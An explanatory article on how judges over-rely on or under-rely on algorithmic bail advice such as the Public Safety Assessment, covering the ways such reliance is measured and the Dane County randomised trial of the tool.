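# Automation bias and algorithm aversion in judges' use of AI advice, and how law can regulate both

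## What AI advice in court looks like and the two ways to misuse it

Judges in many courts now see a computer system's output when they make decisions. The most-studied example is bail in the United States. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person until trial, and on what terms. Dozens of US jurisdictions give the judge a computed risk score at that point, according to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026).

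The judge remains free to ignore the output, so two opposite errors are possible. Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong in the case at hand, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance is following the right advice and rejecting the wrong advice. Courts and legislators have difficulty regulating both errors because a rule that discourages one may encourage the other.

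### Scores, recommendations and text

A risk score is a prediction of how likely a person is to miss court or offend again, produced by a formula or model called a risk assessment instrument. A recommendation proposes what to do with that person, such as releasing them on a signature bond, which in Wisconsin is a signed promise to return with no money paid up front. Generative AI produces a third kind of advice in the form of text, which can be a summary, an answer to a research question or a draft order. A judge might paste in a long police file and get a one-page summary back. That summary affects which facts the judge reads first and which ones the judge overlooks, even though it contains no forecast or instruction.

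Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judging, mention summarisation and document assembly among the legal uses of AI. But they base the review on risk scores, because anyone can check whether a defendant came to court, while the legal correctness of an opinion is much harder to measure. They also found that most risk instruments now in use are "AI" only in a loose sense, since they rest on older statistical techniques rather than machine learning.

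### One bail hearing

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of these older-style instruments, a points table that a clerk could complete by hand. Researchers built it from about 750,000 cases, with funding from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports courts in using the PSA.

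On 25 May 2018 Eddie Armstrong, aged 27, had his bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, after 11 days in jail. WisContext's *Data-Driven Tools Increasingly Aid Judges In Pretrial Jail Decisions* (2019) followed the case. Before such a hearing a court employee looks up the person's record and enters nine factors, without any interview. Each factor adds points towards one or more of three outcomes, as Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out:

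| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | see next row |
| Current violent offence | – | – | 2, plus 1 if aged 20 or younger |
| Charge already pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 for any prior conviction | 1 | 1 for any prior conviction |
| Prior felony conviction | (same point, counted once) | 1 | (same point, counted once) |
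| Prior violent conviction | – | 1, or 2 if three or more | 1, or 2 if three or more |
| Missed court date in past two years | 2, or 4 if two or more | 1, or 2 if two or more | – |
| Older missed court date | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

The points for failure to appear and for new arrest then convert into scores from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. The points for new violent arrest convert into a yes-or-no flag.

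Armstrong scored 4 for failure to appear and 3 for new arrest, with no violence flag, and the reported facts are enough to reconstruct these results. He had other charges pending and had missed one court date. If he missed it within the past two years and had no prior convictions, his pending charges add 1 point for failure to appear and the missed date adds 2, for a total of 3, which converts to a score of 4. On the same assumptions, the pending charges add 3 points for new arrest and the missed date adds 1, for a total of 4, which converts to a score of 3. One of his cases arose from a fight with his fiancée. Even if court staff counted that as a current violent offence, he would have 3 points on the violence scale, one short of the flag.

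The scores are national, but a fixed local rule turns them into a recommendation, so the recommendation reflects local policy. Dane County called its rule the Decision Making Framework, and for Armstrong it produced a signature bond with no conditions. Another place can attach a different consequence to the same scores. In the grid in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, a 4 and a 3 lead to release with "standard supervision", including a monthly meeting. Dane County's framework also had three tiers of cash bail. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) now advises that a local grid should never include financial conditions.

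The judge then decides at a short hearing. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) observed these hearings for *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* and found that they typically last three to seven minutes. The court commissioner, the judicial officer who sets bail in Dane County, has the charges and a police affidavit, and hears from a prosecutor and a public defender. The defender can raise facts that the PSA leaves out, such as a job or family nearby. In Armstrong's case, the prosecution asked for $300 in cash, which his lawyer thought he was unlikely to find. Commissioner Brian Asmus called it "a close call" and followed the PSA.

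Whether that decision was right depends on how failure to appear is defined. Armstrong came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record. In October he missed a morning sentencing hearing because he thought it was in the afternoon, but he turned up later that day and the court cancelled the warrant it had planned. The PSA counts a failure to appear only where the court responds to the absence with a warrant or something similar, so by that measure he probably did not fail. On a stricter measure, his release was a false negative, which in bail means releasing someone who then misses court or offends. A false positive means restricting someone who would have caused no harm if released. If Asmus had asked for the $300 and Armstrong had stayed in jail, nobody would have found out whether he would have come back. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it hides errors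 among the people courts detain.

Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires two further judgements. The first is the level of risk at which the advice should change from release to restriction, which data on past defendants do not supply. A lower threshold catches more people who would offend but also restricts more people who would not, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice between those errors as a matter of values. The second judgement is whether the restriction would help. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score estimates what happens if the court does not intervene. Two defendants can have the same high score although cash bail would prevent an offence by one and make no difference to the other, and for some people it could be counterproductive.

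### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its accuracy in the case justifies. The concept comes from aviation psychology. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-aided pathology, credits it to the psychologists Mosier and Skitka, whose work on it dates from the 1990s. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the classic example of a pilot in a highly automated cockpit who relies on automated cues and stops looking for information independently.

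The resulting mistakes come in two types. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output despite evidence against it. Suppose a court employee enters a missed hearing that belongs to another man with the same name, the recommendation rises to cash bail, and the judge orders cash although the defence lawyer has just pointed out the mix-up. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. Under the PSA's points table, a 25-year-old with no record who is charged with a first-degree violent offence gets 2 points on the violence scale, half of what triggers the flag, and the lowest possible score on the other two scales. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* discusses this kind of case and notes that many jurisdictions add special guidance for it. A judge who skims the affidavit in such a case because there is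 no flag makes an error of omission.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject or discount a system's output although it is at least as accurate as one's own judgment. Experts have been suspected of this since at least 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reported that clinicians were sceptical of evidence that simple formulas outperformed clinical judgment. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the tendency its name. In its forecasting experiments, people became less willing to use an algorithm after watching it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

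Later writers often cite that paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general, which it did not find. Before participants had seen any results, they either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, made this correction and reported an opposite effect. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave everyone the same advice (163 pounds; the true figure was 164) and let them revise. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from other people. The measure was weight on advice:

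$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}$$

Someone who first estimates 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and revises the estimate to 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.45. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from other people.

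Participants valued the algorithm's advice above other people's but still used it too little. Someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should usually give it a weight of about 0.5, and this advice deserved more because it was the average of 415 people's guesses. Another experiment by Logg and colleagues seems more relevant to judges. Seventy US national security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, discounted advice from any source, and so forecast less accurately than lay people who had received the same algorithmic advice. Their experience didn't prevent under-reliance, though none of them were judges, and guessing weights or world events is very different from setting bail.

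Two reviews of the evidence suggest different answers to whether judges are more likely to trust AI advice too much or too little. In *We and It*, a review of 118 experiments, Chugunova and Sele (2020) conclude that people readily accept algorithmic support, sometimes too readily, but resist handing over the decision itself. Judges keep the decision, so on this account over-reliance is the greater worry. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most evidence of automation bias comes from diagnostic tasks, where there is a fact to find, such as a fault in an engine. Evidence of aversion comes mostly from predictions about the future, where any forecaster will sometimes be wrong. Bail decisions involve such a prediction, while a legal research answer is closer to a diagnosis, since somebody can check whether the cited case exists. The same judge might therefore be too sceptical of a risk score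 and too trusting of a fluent summary. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares US military cadets with the general public, links the current emphasis on automation bias to the way AI now fails, which is more often through plausible falsehoods than obvious breakdowns. It also warns that aversion can be just as harmful.

### Disagreement, error and bias

On the day of Armstrong's hearing, another man, Cornell Watson, came before a commissioner in the same building. The PSA recommended a signature bond for him too. He faced six felony charges, including bail jumping, and the prosecutor wanted $3,000. The commissioner set cash bail of $1,000, as the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism's *Can Data-Driven Pretrial Decisions Fight Bias?* reported. Departing from the recommendation like this is called an override.

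An override shows only that the commissioner disagreed with the advice. To call it an error, we would need to know what Watson would have done if released without paying. To call it a bias, we would need a pattern over many cases and evidence of how accurate the advice and the commissioner each were. Error and bias can occur separately. A judge who carefully checks a recommendation, finds nothing wrong and follows it to a bad result has over-relied on it without automation bias. A judge who rejects every recommendation out of dislike for computers shows algorithm aversion, even though the rejections will occasionally be right.

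Totals don't settle the matter either. In Dane County's figures (2021), the framework recommended cash bail above $2,500 in 28.8% of cases, and commissioners ordered it in 6.1%. That gap is equally consistent with commissioners underrating danger and with the framework being too harsh.

A judge can also accept the prediction in full but depart from the recommendation because the law gives weight to something the tool leaves out. Wisconsin's bail statute, as Greiner and colleagues set it out, lists the number and gravity of the charges and the potential penalty as factors to consider. The PSA records only whether the current offence is violent, so Watson's six felonies could matter a good deal under the statute while barely affecting his scores. The gap is wider in sentencing, because judges there ordinarily consider what the offender deserves and what will deter others. A judge who imprisons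 someone for a grave crime does not contradict a tool's prediction that the person is very unlikely to repeat it.

The law can also rule out certain aims. Once a Wisconsin commissioner decides on cash bail, the statute limits the amount to what is necessary to make the defendant appear, so the commissioner may not set a higher sum as punishment in advance. States also differ on which risks are relevant. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) contrast Arizona and Iowa, where judges weigh both flight and new crime, with New York, where the provision they cite concerned only the risk of not appearing. Under a provision like New York's, a judge has good reason to depart from a recommendation that is more severe because of a high new-arrest score, even if the score is accurate.

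Legal aims excuse only some overrides, depending on the reason the judge gives. A judge who departs from the advice because the offence is serious is making a value judgement, which a later arrest or missed hearing cannot refute. But if the reason is that "this one will run", the judge is making a rival prediction, and researchers can test such predictions against what released defendants later do.

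## How over-reliance and under-reliance are measured

To identify over-reliance or under-reliance, researchers need to know the system's recommendation, the judge's final decision, what the judge would have decided without the advice, and which decision was right. Laboratory experiments can provide the last two facts, which ordinary court records usually lack. A court can easily count how often its judges' final decisions match the recommendations, but that count alone is a poor guide to whether the judges use the advice well.

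### Why an agreement rate measures neither error

Suppose a judge decides 200 cases, each with two possible answers, before seeing any advice. The judge then sees advice on every case and may change the decision. The first decisions match the advice in 140 cases, and 112 of those decisions are right. In the other 60 cases the two differ, so exactly one is right. The advice is right in 36 of these and the judge's first decision in 24. The judge alone therefore gets 112 + 24 = 136 cases right, and the advice alone gets 112 + 36 = 148.

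Suppose two judges, A and B, both made these first decisions. Both keep their decisions in the 140 cases where the advice agreed with them. Each switches to the advice in 30 of the 60 cases where it disagreed, but they switch in different cases.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision matches the advice | 170 of 200 | 170 of 200 |
| Switches when the advice is right | 20 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
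| Switches when the advice is wrong | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Right decisions in total | 146 | 166 |

Both judges agree with the advice 85% of the time. But Judge A gets 2 fewer cases right than the court would by adopting every recommendation, while Judge B gets 18 more right.

Most of the 85% isn't reliance, since a judge who never looked at the recommendations would still match 70% of them. Some researchers therefore use the switch fraction, which measures how often people change their first answer to match the advice. This excludes coincidental agreement, but A and B each switched 30 times, so it doesn't distinguish them either. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that eight reported agreement and eight reported switching. They point out that neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate.

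The same agreement rate can produce very different levels of accuracy, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. If the advice is right in 70% of cases and a person follows it in 70%, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40%, when every rejected recommendation was right, to 100%, when the person rejects exactly the wrong ones. For advice that is 74% accurate and followed 85% of the time, as in the example, the range is 59% to 89%.

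The score for quality of reliance is a person's position within that range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. When agreement is higher than the accuracy of the advice, this score equals the share of overrides that were correct. Judge A overrode the advice 30 times and was right in 14, which gives 0.47. Judge B was right in 24 of 30, which gives 0.8. Someone who overrode at random would score about 0.26, because 26% of the recommendations are wrong. So Judge A has some ability to spot bad advice, but not enough to improve accuracy by overriding it, because that requires more than half of the overrides to be correct.

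### Two rates of appropriate reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Relative AI reliance is how often people whose first answer was wrong switch to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people whose first answer was right keep it when the advice is wrong.

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

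$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept}}{\text{cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

Judge A followed correct advice in 20 of 36 cases (56%) and rejected wrong advice in 14 of 24 (58%). Judge B did so in 30 of 36 (83%) and 24 of 24 (100%). Judge A therefore under-relied in 16 cases and over-relied in 10, while Judge B under-relied in 6 and never over-relied.

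Both rates leave out the 140 cases of initial agreement because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can tell in such a case whether the person relied on the system or already held the same view. In 28 of these cases, judge and advice were both wrong. If over-reliance means following wrong advice whatever the cause, Judge A did so in 38 cases, not 10. Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical difference between a system that leads someone to abandon a right answer and one that confirms a mistake the person would have made anyway. The count of 10 seems better for a court deciding whether a tool does harm, but for a legislator who expects judges to catch the tool's mistakes, it's more relevant that Judge A followed the advice in 38 of the 52 cases where it was wrong.

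The two rates need to be read together, because a judge can achieve perfect self-reliance by ignoring all advice, or perfect AI reliance by accepting all of it. Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on 199 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, first alone and then with a system's advice. They chose the reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time. When the system gave no explanations, participants switched from a wrong answer to right advice 30% of the time and kept a right answer despite wrong advice 72% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the second figure as a fairly high ability to recognise wrong advice.

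That interpretation looks too generous. People who kept a right answer 72% of the time switched to wrong advice the other 28%, and they switched to right advice only 30% of the time. They changed their minds at almost the same rate whether the advice was right or wrong, as stubborn people would if they could not tell which it was. When the system also highlighted the words behind its verdict, the figures were 39% and 31%, a somewhat clearer difference. Judge A's figures are 56% and 42%, and Judge B's are 83% and 0%.

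A single overall rate can mislead in a similar way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on whether participants followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise the overall rate, even if they are no better at spotting mistakes.

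Calculating the two rates also requires people to make a decision before they see the advice, and asking for one may change their behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may anchor on their initial guess, and that in many real decisions no one judges the case independently first. A bail commissioner who has the score from the start of a hearing, for example, never forms an unaided view, so the rates cannot be calculated.

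### Weight of advice

Sentence lengths and bail amounts are numbers, so a judge can move part of the way towards a recommendation. Researchers measure this movement with the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first answer towards the advice, divided by the full gap between the two. Logg and colleagues applied this measure to guesses of a man's weight. A judge who has 24 months in mind, sees a recommendation of 36 and imposes 27 has moved 3 of the 12 months, a weight of 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1.

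*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Because these figures concern how good the adviser appeared, a court that introduces its software to judges as "validated" may increase the weight they give it, whether or not it predicts well locally.

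The weight cannot be calculated when the advice equals the first answer, because the formula would divide by zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, excluded the 2.3% of answers where this happened. It also treats the weight as well defined only if the final answer lies between the first answer and the advice. If a judge starts at 24 months, finds the advice of 36 outrageous and drops to 20, the weight is about −0.33, which makes no sense as a share of influence. The weight can also mislead when the advice is close to the first answer. If the judge starts at 24 months and the advice is 25, an increase of one month counts as complete adoption.

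*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that an average can hide very different behaviour. Suppose ten judges each plan a 24-month sentence and the AI recommends 36 months. If each judge moves to 30, the average weight given to the advice is 0.5. If five adopt the advice and five ignore it, the average is also 0.5, but offenders in identical cases get sentences that differ by a year.

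Weight of advice measures how far a judge moves from an initial decision toward the advice. Researchers can calculate it without knowing the correct sentence, which makes it convenient for studying sentencing, but it doesn't show whether the judge relied on the advice too much or too little. Suppose a judge initially chooses 24 months, sees an AI recommendation of 36, and settles on 27, giving a weight of 0.25. That weight is too high if the AI's recommendation was based on someone else's criminal record, and too low if the judge arrived at 24 months by misreading the statute.

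### Too much reliance or poor discrimination?

Judge A's results suggest both under-reliance and over-reliance, as those terms are usually used. A did better with the advice than without it but worse than the advice alone, which suggests that A relied on it too little. But 38 of A's 54 mistakes came from following wrong advice and only 16 from rejecting right advice, which suggests that A relied on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found the same contradiction in published experiments and proposed separating how often someone follows advice from how well they choose when to follow it.

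They define the reliance level as the probability that a judge follows the advice when it differs from the judge's own first answer. For both A and B it is 30/60 = 0.5. They compare this with an imaginary, perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case file, the judge's first answer and the advice, and must choose between the two answers. If the decision-maker has to use one source for all 200 cases, the best choice is the advice, which is right in 148. This score is the baseline. If the decision-maker can choose case by case, and the files always show which answer is right, the score is 112 + 60 = 172, which is the benchmark. Reaching it means following the advice in 36 of the 60 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 0.6.

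The next step is to ask how well the rational decision-maker would do at the judges' own level of 0.5. With only 30 switches allowed, this person would spend them all on cases where the advice is right and get 112 + 30 + 24 = 166. The distance from 172 to 166 is the loss from relying too little. Any further distance down to the judge's actual result is the loss from choosing the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the most that combining judge and advice could add, here 172 − 148 = 24:

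$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{172 - 166}{24} = 0.25 \qquad \text{discrimination loss of Judge A} = \frac{166 - 146}{24} \approx 0.83$$

Judge B has the same reliance loss as Judge A but no discrimination loss. Telling Judge A to trust the system more would address the reliance loss, which is A's smaller problem. Judge A mostly needs help recognising which recommendations to trust.

No judge could reach 172 with real case files, because some outcomes depend on chance. Guo and colleagues treat a benchmark calculated this way as an upper bound, and get a lower one by grouping similar cases. If the 30 cases that Judge B found were the most anyone could identify from the files, the benchmark would fall to 166 and the reliance loss would disappear. Judge A would still be 20 cases short, so the diagnosis of poor discrimination is the more robust of the two.

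On this account both judges under-rely, since 0.5 is below 0.6. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest a different rule of thumb, comparing overall agreement with the accuracy of the advice. By that rule both judges over-rely, since 85% is above 74%. The 28 shared mistakes cause much of this conflict, because they raise agreement even though no one deferred. A headline saying that judges "over-rely" on AI is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the researchers used.

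Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. Explanations of the advice did not help, which the original researchers blamed on over-reliance. Participants did follow the advice more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Another experiment asked people to judge whether defendants would be rearrested. With advice, participants did better than unaided people at stating a probability, but about the same at giving a yes-or-no answer. That is discouraging for bail, where the judge must eventually make a yes-or-no decision.

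Later work measures how much useful information the advice contains. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as how much it would reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. For an assistant, the relevant quantity is the joint value of the human's information and the system's. A highly accurate score adds little if it repeats what the judge has already read in the file. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies a similar idea to an experiment on spotting faked videos. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the total possible information value, and people's unaided decisions carried about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions carried about 30%, so more than half of the predictions' value was lost.

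These measures also avoid judging people purely by hindsight. Suppose a system recommends releasing someone with a 10% risk of offending, the judge agrees, and the person offends. A simple count would treat this as over-reliance, even though one in ten such people will offend on average. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must allow for the limited information available at the time of the decision. To apply such a definition, researchers need enough similar cases to estimate what a well-informed judge should have expected.

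### The outcomes that courts never see

In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the experimenter knows which reviews are fake. A bail court can't observe whether a defendant it detained would have been arrested again or missed a hearing if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. A new arrest or missed hearing may reveal that a judge was wrong to release someone, whether the judge over-relied on advice to release or under-relied on advice to detain. No such evidence exists when a judge wrongly detains someone, either by following bad advice to detain or by rejecting sound advice to release. A court that reviews only known failures will therefore miss these mistaken detentions.

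Researchers can estimate how detained people would have behaved by assuming that they would have behaved like released people with the same score, but this assumes that the judge has no useful private information. Suppose 100 defendants have identical scores, and a judge releases 80, of whom 8 miss court. Applying the same 10% rate to the 20 in jail predicts 2 more failures. But the judge may have jailed those 20 because of something absent from the data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of what a judge might notice but a tool would not take into account. Perhaps 10 of the 20 would have missed court if the judge read such signs well, whereas 2 may be about right if the judge merely disliked their manner. Researchers study overrides to find out whether judges have useful private information, so they should not assume the answer. Better approaches include randomising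 which cases come with advice and comparing judges at equal release rates.

Over-reliance and under-reliance are harder to measure in sentencing, because no later event shows that a sentence of 30 months was right and one of 36 wrong. Researchers also cannot infer a judge's prediction from the sentence, since a judge may accept a high risk score and still be lenient because the offender is young. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. It is smaller in bail decisions where the law allows judges to consider only risk.

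Rearrest is also a poor measure of offending. Many crimes go unreported, and the chance of arrest depends partly on how many police are nearby. If released defendants from two neighbourhoods offend at the same rate, but police catch 60% of offenders in the first and 30% in the second, defendants from the first will appear twice as dangerous. A judge who overrides the tool to release people from the first neighbourhood will appear to make twice as many mistakes, and a tool trained on past arrests will look better than it is. For this reason, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more confidence in studies of missed court dates, although courts differ in what they count as a failure to appear.

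### Errors with unequal costs

The worked example treats every wrong decision as equally bad, which few people would accept for bail. Suppose a system recommends detaining 100 people, of whom 30 would commit an offence if released. A judge who follows every recommendation detains 70 people needlessly. Whether that is over-reliance depends on how the court weighs offences against needless detentions. If it considers one offence worse than about 2.3 needless detentions (70/30), following the advice was better than releasing all 100 people, even though the advice was wrong in most cases. Similarly, Imai and colleagues concluded from early data on the PSA that its recommendations may be needlessly severe unless a jurisdiction gives enough weight to avoiding missed hearings and new crimes. The formulas of Guo and colleagues can use any weighting of the different errors, but someone has to choose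 it.

Unequal costs also mean that advice can do harm without changing overall accuracy. Signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty, separates a person's ability to tell cases apart from the amount of evidence they demand. In bail, let $H$ be the share of would-be offenders whom a judge restricts and $F$ the share of harmless people whom the judge restricts. Then

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

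where $Z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A judge with $H$ = 69% and $F$ = 31% has a sensitivity $d'$ of about 1 and a threshold $c$ of 0. One with $H$ = 84% and $F$ = 50% also has a sensitivity of about 1, but a threshold of −0.5. The second judge is no better at telling dangerous people from harmless ones and simply restricts on weaker evidence. If half the defendants would offend, the two are right in 69% and 67% of cases, a difference that a small study could easily miss.

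Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this sort among 290 people who judged whether sets of words contained a given theme. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between those who had AI recommendations and those who worked alone, but those with recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present. This task is very different from a bail decision, and the result doesn't establish that a risk score would make judges more severe, but it is a reason to report false positives and false negatives separately.

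### How an experiment changes the judge

Laboratory experiments avoid many of these problems, but they study other people in place of judges. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online workers. Participants also tend to receive short, relevant summaries, whereas a judge has to pick through police reports and victim statements. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that even in experiments with real judges, the design of the trial can change how far the judge responds to advice.

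They define responsiveness as the probability that a judge follows the advice when it differs from what the judge would otherwise do. Most studies treat this as a fixed trait. Raji and Liu let it vary with the judge's recent experience, in three ways:

- A judge who sees advice in a larger share of cases responds to it more, because people prefer a consistent routine.
- A judge who sees many "high risk" labels responds less, because courts have limited capacity to act on them.
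- A judge who sees the system make mistakes responds less, because trust falls.

The person running the trial controls all of these by choosing how many cases come with advice, where to set the high-risk threshold and which model to test.

To illustrate the first effect, suppose the advice calls for cash bail in 20 percentage points more cases than judges would order by themselves, and a judge's responsiveness is 0.3 plus 0.4 times the share of cases with advice. If two judges each see advice in a random half of their cases, their responsiveness is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the advice raises the cash bail rate by 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. If instead one judge always sees advice and the other never does, the first judge's responsiveness is 0.7 and the measured effect is 14 points. The advice and the judges' dispositions are the same in both trials, but only the second trial resembles a court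 using the tool in every case.

If frequent high-risk labels wear judges out, a trial that shows advice in half the cases will instead overstate the effect of full adoption.

Raji and Liu ran simulations on data from a trial in Dane County, where a single judge saw the PSA in every second case. Changing how the advice was distributed among simulated judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, and hardly at all for white men. Lowering the threshold for a high-risk label or making the advice less accurate reduced the measured effect. The modeller chooses how simulated judges behave, so these results show how large the distortion could be if the assumed psychology is right. They aren't evidence that the Dane County judge behaved this way.

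Imai and colleagues tested whether advice in one case affected decisions in later ones, and found no significant evidence that it did. Raji and Liu reply that the test only reshuffles the order of cases. Half the cases have advice in every reshuffling, so the test would not detect a judge who had got into the habit of partly ignoring the PSA. They recommend trials that also randomise how much advice each judge receives. Such trials need many judges, because with only two or three, a researcher could easily mistake one judge's habitual severity for an effect of the advice.

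## A randomised trial with real bail decisions

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County gave its court commissioners the PSA in a randomly chosen half of bail hearings. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2025) used data from this trial to test whether the advice made bail decisions more accurate. They found that commissioners followed the recommendation slightly more often when they saw it, but made about as many errors as they did without it. They also estimated that a court that applied every recommendation automatically would have ordered more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners did.

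### What the county randomised

County staff looked up the criminal record of every eligible defendant, but they printed the PSA only for the half of cases assigned to receive it. The printout went to the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, according to a summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The trial therefore compares a courtroom that has the PSA with one that doesn't, and the PSA's effect includes any signature bond that a defence lawyer won by pointing to a low score.

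Ben-Michael and colleagues classify each decision as either a signature bond or cash bail of any amount, and ignore conditions such as drug testing. They analyse 1,891 cases, using only each person's first arrest in the period so that advice in one case could not affect the same person's next case. These interim data cover about 40% of the trial's cases. The main outcome is a new arrest, which happened in 25% of cases.

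### How the trial measures a change in unseen errors

In this trial, a false negative is a signature bond followed by a new arrest, and a false positive is cash bail for a defendant who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Nobody can count the false positives because of the selective labels problem. Even when a defendant pays the bail and goes free, the court learns only how that person behaves with money at stake. But random assignment lets researchers measure how much the number of false positives changes when commissioners see the advice.

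Random assignment means that, apart from chance, harmless people make up the same share of both groups. Each of them gets either a signature bond, which is a true negative (TN), or cash bail, which is a false positive (FP). The two shares must therefore add up to the same total whether the court shows the advice or hides it:

$$FP_{\text{shown}} + TN_{\text{shown}} = FP_{\text{hidden}} + TN_{\text{hidden}}$$

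Rearranging gives

$$FP_{\text{shown}} - FP_{\text{hidden}} = -\,(TN_{\text{shown}} - TN_{\text{hidden}})$$

The court can observe true negatives, because these are people on signature bonds who stay out of trouble. If their share rises by 3 percentage points when commissioners see the advice, the share of false positives must have fallen by 3 points.

False negatives (FN) are also visible, so the researchers can combine the two kinds of error into one measure of risk:

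$$R(\ell) = FN + \ell \times FP$$

The weight $\ell$ expresses how bad an unnecessary cash bail order is compared with a release that ends in a new arrest. With $\ell = 1$ the two are equally bad, and $R$ is simply the share of decisions that were wrong. Substituting the result above, the effect of showing the advice is

$$R_{\text{shown}} - R_{\text{hidden}} = (FN_{\text{shown}} - FN_{\text{hidden}}) - \ell \times (TN_{\text{shown}} - TN_{\text{hidden}})$$

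and every term on the right is observable.

Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without the advice, commissioners give 750 signature bonds, and 150 of those people are arrested again while 600 are not. With the advice, they give 800, and 170 are arrested again while 630 are not. False negatives (releases that end in arrest) rise by 20 and true negatives by 30, so false positives (unnecessary cash bail orders) fall by 30. They might have fallen from 100 to 70 or from 200 to 170, and we can't tell which from the data. If the two errors are equally bad, the advice has improved decisions, with 10 fewer errors per 1,000 cases. But if a false positive is only half as bad as a false negative, avoiding 30 false positives makes up for only 15 of the 20 extra false negatives, and the advice has made decisions slightly worse.

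The argument holds only if the advice affects defendants' behaviour solely through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. Defendants are not supposed to know whether the commissioner had the PSA, because knowing could change how they behave. But Associated Press (2019) reported that at Eddie Armstrong's hearing, Commissioner Asmus announced in front of him that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". Such a remark probably rarely changes whether someone reoffends.

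Supervision is a more serious problem. Greiner and colleagues explain that when a commissioner referred a defendant to the county's pretrial office without naming a supervision level, the office used the level on the PSA printout if there was one and its own judgement otherwise. So two people with the same signature bond could get different supervision depending on their random assignment. If the PSA led to closer supervision that prevented some arrests, the calculation would wrongly count this as the result of better decisions by the commissioners. The size of this effect is unknown.

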